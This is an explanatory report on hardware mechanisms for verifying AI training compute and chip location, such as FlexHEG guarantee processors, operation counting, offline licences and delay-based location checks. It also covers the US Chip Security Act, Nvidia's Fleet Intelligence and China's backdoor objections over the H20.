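The system software can identify a model by hashing the memory locations that the prover declared. If the model is spread over many chips, each chip hashes its own shard, and the hashes form a Merkle tree whose root hash identifies the whole model. It is harder to establish that those locations hold the real weights. A prover could declare a harmless model, train a different one elsewhere in memory, and hide the finished weights in output that looks like ordinary data.

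Baker and colleagues suggest checking for patterns that are typical of training. Chips that train a model together regularly combine their results to update the weights, so the data in the declared locations should be part of that exchange. At the end of the run, the weights should be the main output. The software could also require the training program to have a fixed mathematical form:

g_i = ∇L(f(W_i, X_i))

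W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

W_i is the weights at step i, X_i the batch of data, f the model's calculation, L its error and g_i the gradient. The update rule u turns the gradients into the change in the weights. Baker and colleagues would limit u to a short program, such as one under 10,000 characters.

Under this rule, a prover could not simply hide finished weights in its "training data" and copy them into the model. It would have to disguise the copying as part of the calculation of f and L, so the verifier could concentrate its checks there, perhaps with an AI model that reads code. Most common training methods fit this form. But Baker and colleagues list confirming the code and the declared locations, which the prover may be disguising, as an open research challenge.

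### Why existing chips are unlikely to be secure enough

Certificates are only as reliable as the chips that sign them. Baker and colleagues judge the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust, for several reasons:

- **Track record:** Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.
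- **Security practices:** Chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for finding flaws, and its GPUs handle security on a processor that also has other tasks.
- **Competing priorities:** Better security can slow a chip down or delay its release.
- **Supply chains:** The verifier may not trust the chip's designer or manufacturer. Inspectors could strip sample chips layer by layer and scan them, but a modern chip can have up to 100 layers.
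- **Operating environment:** The prover controls the building and the network, and can attack the chips through either.
- **Repairs:** No update can remove a flaw in the circuits, and replacing millions of chips would cost many billions of dollars.

These problems are worse when one chip both does the work and reports on it, because improving security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole AI chip. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip checks will have flaws that can't be repaired. They allow that existing features might still prove secure enough, though the extraction of attestation keys from fully updated servers in October 2025 made that harder to believe.

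### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) move the checks to separate hardware. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, commissioned a three-part study of the idea. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a sealed enclosure that contains an AI chip, its memory and a small guarantee processor. The guarantee processor checks data entering or leaving the enclosure against agreed rules. The processor can then sign a statement that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign anything.

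A guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its designers could publish the complete plans without giving away trade secrets, and inspectors could check randomly chosen processors against those plans. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for it is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Other companies already make replacement cards, and a processor there can observe the data that servers exchange. Encrypting that traffic would take computation equal to about 0.5 per cent of an H100's capacity, compared with about 11 per cent for the traffic between the chip and its memory.

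The guarantee processor can also repeat a random part of the AI chip's calculations. A Blackwell chip has 192 similar computing units, so a processor with about half a per cent of the chip's computing power could check one unit at a time. But a guarantee processor on the network card would have to read the chip's memory through other components, which a sophisticated attacker might alter to return false data. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has yet worked out how much routing all the chip's data through it would slow the chip.

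The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. In April 2025, only four devices on the market had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such protection. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single AI chip.

Even when the plans are published, the designer may have included a subtle weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. The blocs could also place one enclosure inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think the agreement could survive an increase in security costs from, for example, 5 to 10 per cent. Both blocs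 would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Enforcing a limit on training requires counting the operations that went into a model. Each guarantee processor can count the work of its own chip, but adding up the totals that chips pass on would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If B reports a total of 3,000 and A adds its own 2,000, A will record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000.

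Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip:

1. The owner turns every chip off and on again, which clears its memory. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. As the chip works, the guarantee processor updates the count.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches its log, which lists every chip that could have contributed to the data and the count for each.
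4. The receiving processor adds any new entries to its own log. If both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

In the example, B's log lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. When the data return to A, A's log already lists its own 2,000 operations, so A adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

In a realistic case, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP after about 289 days. At 28 bytes per chip, the log would be about 280 kilobytes for 10,000 chips and 28 megabytes for a million. The larger log is small compared with a transfer of several gigabytes, but it could be a burden if the chips exchanged many short messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips.

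The owner could try to get around the limit by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were new data. The count would begin again at zero. The guarantee processor therefore hashes all data from outside and records the hash. An auditor must either have inspected the data with that hash or confirm that the hash is at least, say, three months old. An entry on a public blockchain could also prove its age. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^27 would need ten stages with nine waits of three months between them, or more than two years. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and arrive at 30 months.)

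The totals are correct only if each chip's count is correct. The simplest source for that count is the chip's built-in performance counters, but Ansari points out that manufacturers designed these for debugging, not to resist tampering. Power consumption is harder to fake but gives only a rough estimate. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chips may use from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their computing capacity, depending on the workload.

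Rules about the kind of training, such as a ban on reinforcement learning, would require a log of the calculations themselves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of log data per second. A million chips working together would produce 10 gigabytes per second, faster than one solid-state drive can store it, so the devices would have to share the analysis. Petrie and Aarne want ambitious research to concentrate on this kind of log. But even a complete log would not show how someone intends to use the results. For example, Petrie and colleagues note that a search for software vulnerabilities involves the same calculations whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

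### Reports, locks and licences

A certificate can reveal a violation only after the chip has done the work, while a compliance-locked chip does not run forbidden work at all. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a reporting system, but a lock needs a stronger one. A state that has decided to leave the agreement openly would not care about leaving traces of tampering, so the enclosure of a locked chip has to disable the chip permanently before anyone can remove the lock.

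One kind of lock is a time-limited licence, a signed file that allows the chip to operate until a certain date. When it expires, the chip slows down or stops unless the owner has installed a new one. Researchers call this offline licensing because the owner can load the file onto the chip without an internet connection. As Petrie and colleagues explain, a remote off-switch works reliably only in this form, because the owner could block a shutdown message but cannot forge a new licence.

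The lock matters most for hidden data centres, whose chips send no certificates but would stop when their last licences ran out. Aarne and Petrie also apply this to "missing" chips. If a state said it had lost 5,000 chips in transit, the other parties could refuse to renew the licences for those chips. This would make the chips useless to a state that had lied, without further harm to one that had told the truth.

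Licences have no effect on chips made without the lock. Baker and colleagues note that the parties would first have to track down the factories that make chips and perhaps also the older data centres. A hidden data centre could also keep working until its licences expired. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of top speed could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes additional duties on developers. Shorter licences would reduce the amount of computation possible before expiry, but they would have to be delivered more often. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending licences over one-way links.

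Ansari describes another design that would build the lock into the AI chip itself. The chip would contain 10,000 small blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, and every block would check the licence separately. Together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. An attacker could not defeat the lock by disabling a single block, but the blocks would be spread over the whole chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

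Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise between reports and externally imposed locks. An owner could lock its own chips for a fixed period and prove to others that it had done so. Two states could each agree to do this if the other did too, and to renew the lock well before it expired. If one state failed to renew, the other would have some warning before the lock expired.

David Dalrymple, who developed the idea of FlexHEG, originally imagined devices that would enforce the rules without reporting anything, so that no authority would need to know who owned the chips or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip cannot recognise malicious intent, and nobody could justify trusting a new technology so completely, so inspectors would have to visit the devices and would need a register of their locations.

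### Who can change the rules

AI methods change quickly, so the parties need a way to update the rules on chips already in use. The guarantee processor installs an update only if at least k of the n authorised parties have signed it, and it counts each signer once. Minor changes could require fewer signatures than major ones, and an update could change the list of signers.

If seven states had one vote each and five signatures were enough to adopt a rule, five states could adopt one that slowed down only the other two states' chips. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason. But if every major power has a veto, the one most willing to take risks effectively decides how strict the rules can be.

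A veto becomes dangerous if the rules also expire. Aarne and Petrie propose that each version of the rules last for a limited time, such as three months, so that owners eventually have to install new ones. If the parties could not agree on the next version, every chip would stop. A state that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign, which would switch off its rivals' computers while its own kept running.

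As remedies, Aarne and Petrie consider letting a majority of the parties, or even a single party, extend the current rules. With only three parties, however, two could refuse an extension to pressure the third. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its hidden chips. To prevent this, each party could keep its signing key in a device that would not sign two conflicting versions of the rules. The details of such a device still need research.

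Chips could also fall back on a small set of permanent rights when the rules expire, such as the right to run any program on a small cluster. This would protect ordinary users, but nobody could force owners to repair a mistake in the permanent rules. Baker and colleagues instead propose that a known group of the prover's own chips issue the licences, while the verifier monitors everything those chips send and receive. The verifier would learn about every licence but could not refuse one.

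Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on reports would probably be more stable than one based on locks. If one side broke a reporting agreement and the other side detected it, the other side could respond at once because its chips would have no locks. Under a locking agreement, it would first have to find a way to unlock them. In their simplified model, breaking the agreement pays only if

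U × (1 − d) × w > 1

Here U is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins. If U is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if w is above about 74 per cent. If U is 2, the threshold falls to about 56 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on how much each state values winning, which nobody can measure.

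### From firmware to new chips

Petrie and Aarne describe a gradual route to flexHEG. Companies can begin with software that records work on existing protected processors. Firmware updates could then give new tasks to small processors already in AI chips, though only the chip's maker can sign them. Next, data centres could replace network cards or other parts with versions that include a guarantee processor. Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips is the most secure option but takes longest. Petrie and colleagues expect companies to pay for much of the early work because they need to protect their models from theft.

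The authors wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade. In April 2025, they estimated that firmware or replacement parts could be ready in two to four years if they were easy to integrate. For new chips, they expected it to take one to four years to change all the leading designs, and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to lose their importance for the most advanced models. Even if manufacturers had begun immediately, the transition to new chips would have ended between about the start of 2029 and early 2033.

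Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four projects (the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the log of calculations and the automated checks) total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them. Baker and colleagues report that flexHEG research received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and that funders announced another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms of all kinds. Together, these sums come to $6.1 million to $14.1 million, near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range.

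A flexHEG prototype existed by April 2025, but it monitored the chip by measuring its power use in detail, without access to the chip's data. In April 2026, Ansari put on-chip counting of operations, including flexHEG, in the third of four feasibility categories, "requires R&D". Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to become widespread enough. Ansari suggests adapting the counters in existing chips for domestic regulation in the meantime, because cooperating cloud companies have less reason to tamper with them.

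## Proving where an exported chip is: US legislation, Nvidia's software and China's objection

Workload certificates and guarantee processors are still research projects, but the US Congress is close to passing a law on a simpler problem, proving where a chip is. The United States bans exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the ban by ordering chips for a permitted country and then shipping them on to China. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report, mentions criminal cases against smuggling rings that allegedly tried to bring more than $160 million of Nvidia chips into China.

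### How a delay limits distance

An internet address is poor evidence of a chip's location, because the owner can route traffic through a computer in another country. The time a signal takes to travel is harder to fake, so a location check adds timing to remote attestation. A landmark server, a computer whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

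Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance to the chip in kilometres is at most

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km. Suppose a company says its chip is in southern Malaysia, and the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km, so it can't be in China.

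An owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. A slow reply proves little, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer could be in Shenzhen or on a congested line in Malaysia. The verifier therefore needs servers close to where the chips should be. But a state might build a radio link, which would be faster than fibre because radio waves travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. With such a link, a 10-millisecond reply would show only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

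The time the chip takes to sign also adds to the limit, by 500 km if signing takes 5 milliseconds. In 1993, the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a remedy that uses a commitment. Before the clock starts, the chip commits to a secret random number, m. The server sends its challenge, a, and the chip immediately returns a ⊕ m, a bit-by-bit combination that takes almost no time to compute. After replying, the chip opens the commitment and signs the whole exchange. A computer nearer to the server could not have sent the right reply without knowing m, and the commitment prevents anyone from choosing m afterwards to match a guessed reply.

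These checks locate the key, so they locate the chip only if the key cannot leave it. An owner who copied the key to a laptop in Singapore could send the chip to Shenzhen and have the laptop reply. Secure boot is also necessary, because altered firmware could give m to the laptop in advance. The attestation keys that researchers extracted in October 2025 belonged to servers' main processors, not to Nvidia's GPUs, but a similar attack on a GPU would defeat the location check.

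### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. The bill has seven cosponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Its original text gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

Later versions allowed other methods. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July, included "ping-based" checks with a trusted landmark server, as described above. Under the draft, a US company could also certify that it still securely controlled and operated its chips abroad.

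The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version on 26 March 2026, 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. A legal attestation is a company's formal statement, not a signed report from a chip. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so it could carry out the law without chip-based proof. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the Secretary could waive some rules if they threatened US competitiveness. The budget office expected the work to require ten more employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

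*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, compares the committee's deadlines with the original ones. The first mechanisms would be due after one year instead of 180 days. The department would have two years instead of one to assess stronger mechanisms, then up to two more to require them. If the Act became law this month with the committee's deadlines, the first would fall in December 2027 and the last in December 2030.

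Rehman also objects that audits need only be "periodic", because an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. A company that had sold 500 chips to a smuggler could borrow 500 others for the day, although inspectors who checked serial numbers would notice the substitution. The committee's version also requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted location, which is important because a smuggled chip would probably stop responding.

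In June 2026, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a version of the Act as a proposed amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. This version kept the one-year deadline and called for "reliable verification" of whether a chip had been illegally diverted.

As of 5 December 2026 the Act is not law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders have approved adding it to the final version of the annual defence bill, the NDAA. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, which they have done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. Eastland describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the department may still be able to choose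 a method that does not measure location.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could certainly meet the requirements. Nvidia never put this in writing and has not confirmed it. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found in September that signal-based checks were the cheapest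 option.

By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The Star reports that it used the chips' confidential computing features and the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet services. Nvidia described the product as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor their GPUs.

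The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia, a program on each server sends the company data such as temperature, power use and errors. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the program also collects a signed attestation report daily or on request, and Nvidia checks that the firmware and settings match approved values. Older Hopper chips, such as the H100, get the monitoring without the attestation.

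In NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, a new machine first appears as "Unassigned", and the customer then puts it into a "compute zone", such as a data centre or country. Neither the guide nor the May announcement describes a measurement of location, so the recorded location is just what the customer has declared. If a company moved a Blackwell server from Malaysia to Shenzhen and kept it connected, the GPU would still pass the integrity check. Disconnecting the server would leave a gap in the inventory that an auditor could ask about.

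The monitoring program runs on the customer's server, and Nvidia publishes its source code. Outsiders can therefore check that it does not spy on the customer, but a dishonest customer could also write a version that sends false temperatures or serial numbers. The GPU's signature would limit such deception on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but the service has no equivalent proof on Hopper.

Political pressure on Nvidia increased in autumn 2026 after reports about Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed had helped provide restricted chips to China. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang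 faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips these companies have, and where, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not announced a start date or explained exactly how it will check locations. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, about one in 200 of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

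A chip's location also does not show who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department issued rules against such remote access in November. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

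### The H20 dispute

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to meet US export limits. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said that, according to US experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

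A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against building kill switches into chips, mainly because criminals and hostile states could exploit a permanent way to disable a chip. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages and turned out to have security flaws. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses and controls them.

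This is a strong argument against a remote off-switch, since someone who stole the controlling key could stop many data centres at once. It is a weaker argument against location checks, because signing a server's challenge gives the server no control over the chip, and Nvidia's chips already sign challenges for attestation. But the feature adds software and a connection to an outside server, and either could contain a flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that such flaws could also affect allied countries. Software experts cited by The Star thought that Nvidia could verify locations without making its products less secure.

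Supporters of the Act also oppose kill switches. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill explicitly forbids them, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). A company could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a law next year requiring advanced processors to have licences to operate. A Chinese buyer could therefore reasonably worry that a location check would later be used to lock the chip.

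Nvidia cannot easily prove that its chips have no backdoor. Chinese engineers could read the monitoring program's source code, but a hidden function might be in the chip's firmware or circuits. A signed reply to a landmark server addresses the American concern that a chip has moved to China, but not China's concern that Washington could control the chips Chinese companies have bought.

Critics also worry that tracking will drive buyers to other suppliers, particularly Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. That could reduce Nvidia's sales and the share of the world's chips that an American mechanism can track. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October. Those figures are weak evidence of the effect of tracking, because US export limits and China's support for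 its own chipmakers also reduce sales.

Buyers elsewhere may accept tracking if it gets them the chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. He was more worried that the new export rules would delay sales to customers who had already passed background checks.

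### What official agreements contain

No agreement between rival states currently uses these mechanisms to check AI chips. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). As announced, neither includes a technical means for the two governments to check each other's chips. At another meeting in November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details.

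The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments within the United States. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Nvidia, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The reported terms do not require hashes of models, attestation reports or location checks. An auditor could ask for them, but auditors hired by American companies would not give China a way to check American compliance.

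The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel assesses AI research, and governments use the dialogue to discuss policy. Neither has the power to inspect data centres, and both are limited to non-military AI.

Location checks for export controls would need changes before two states could use them to monitor a limit on AI chips. A server in Singapore can distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in Shenzhen even if its estimate is off by hundreds of kilometres, but an agreement would have to tie each chip to a declared building. To show that a chip is within 500 metres of a server, the round trip between them must take no more than 5 microseconds at fibre speed, so each data centre would need its own landmark server and chips that replied almost instantly. The other side would also have to guard that server, because an owner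 who could move it with the chips could hide the move.
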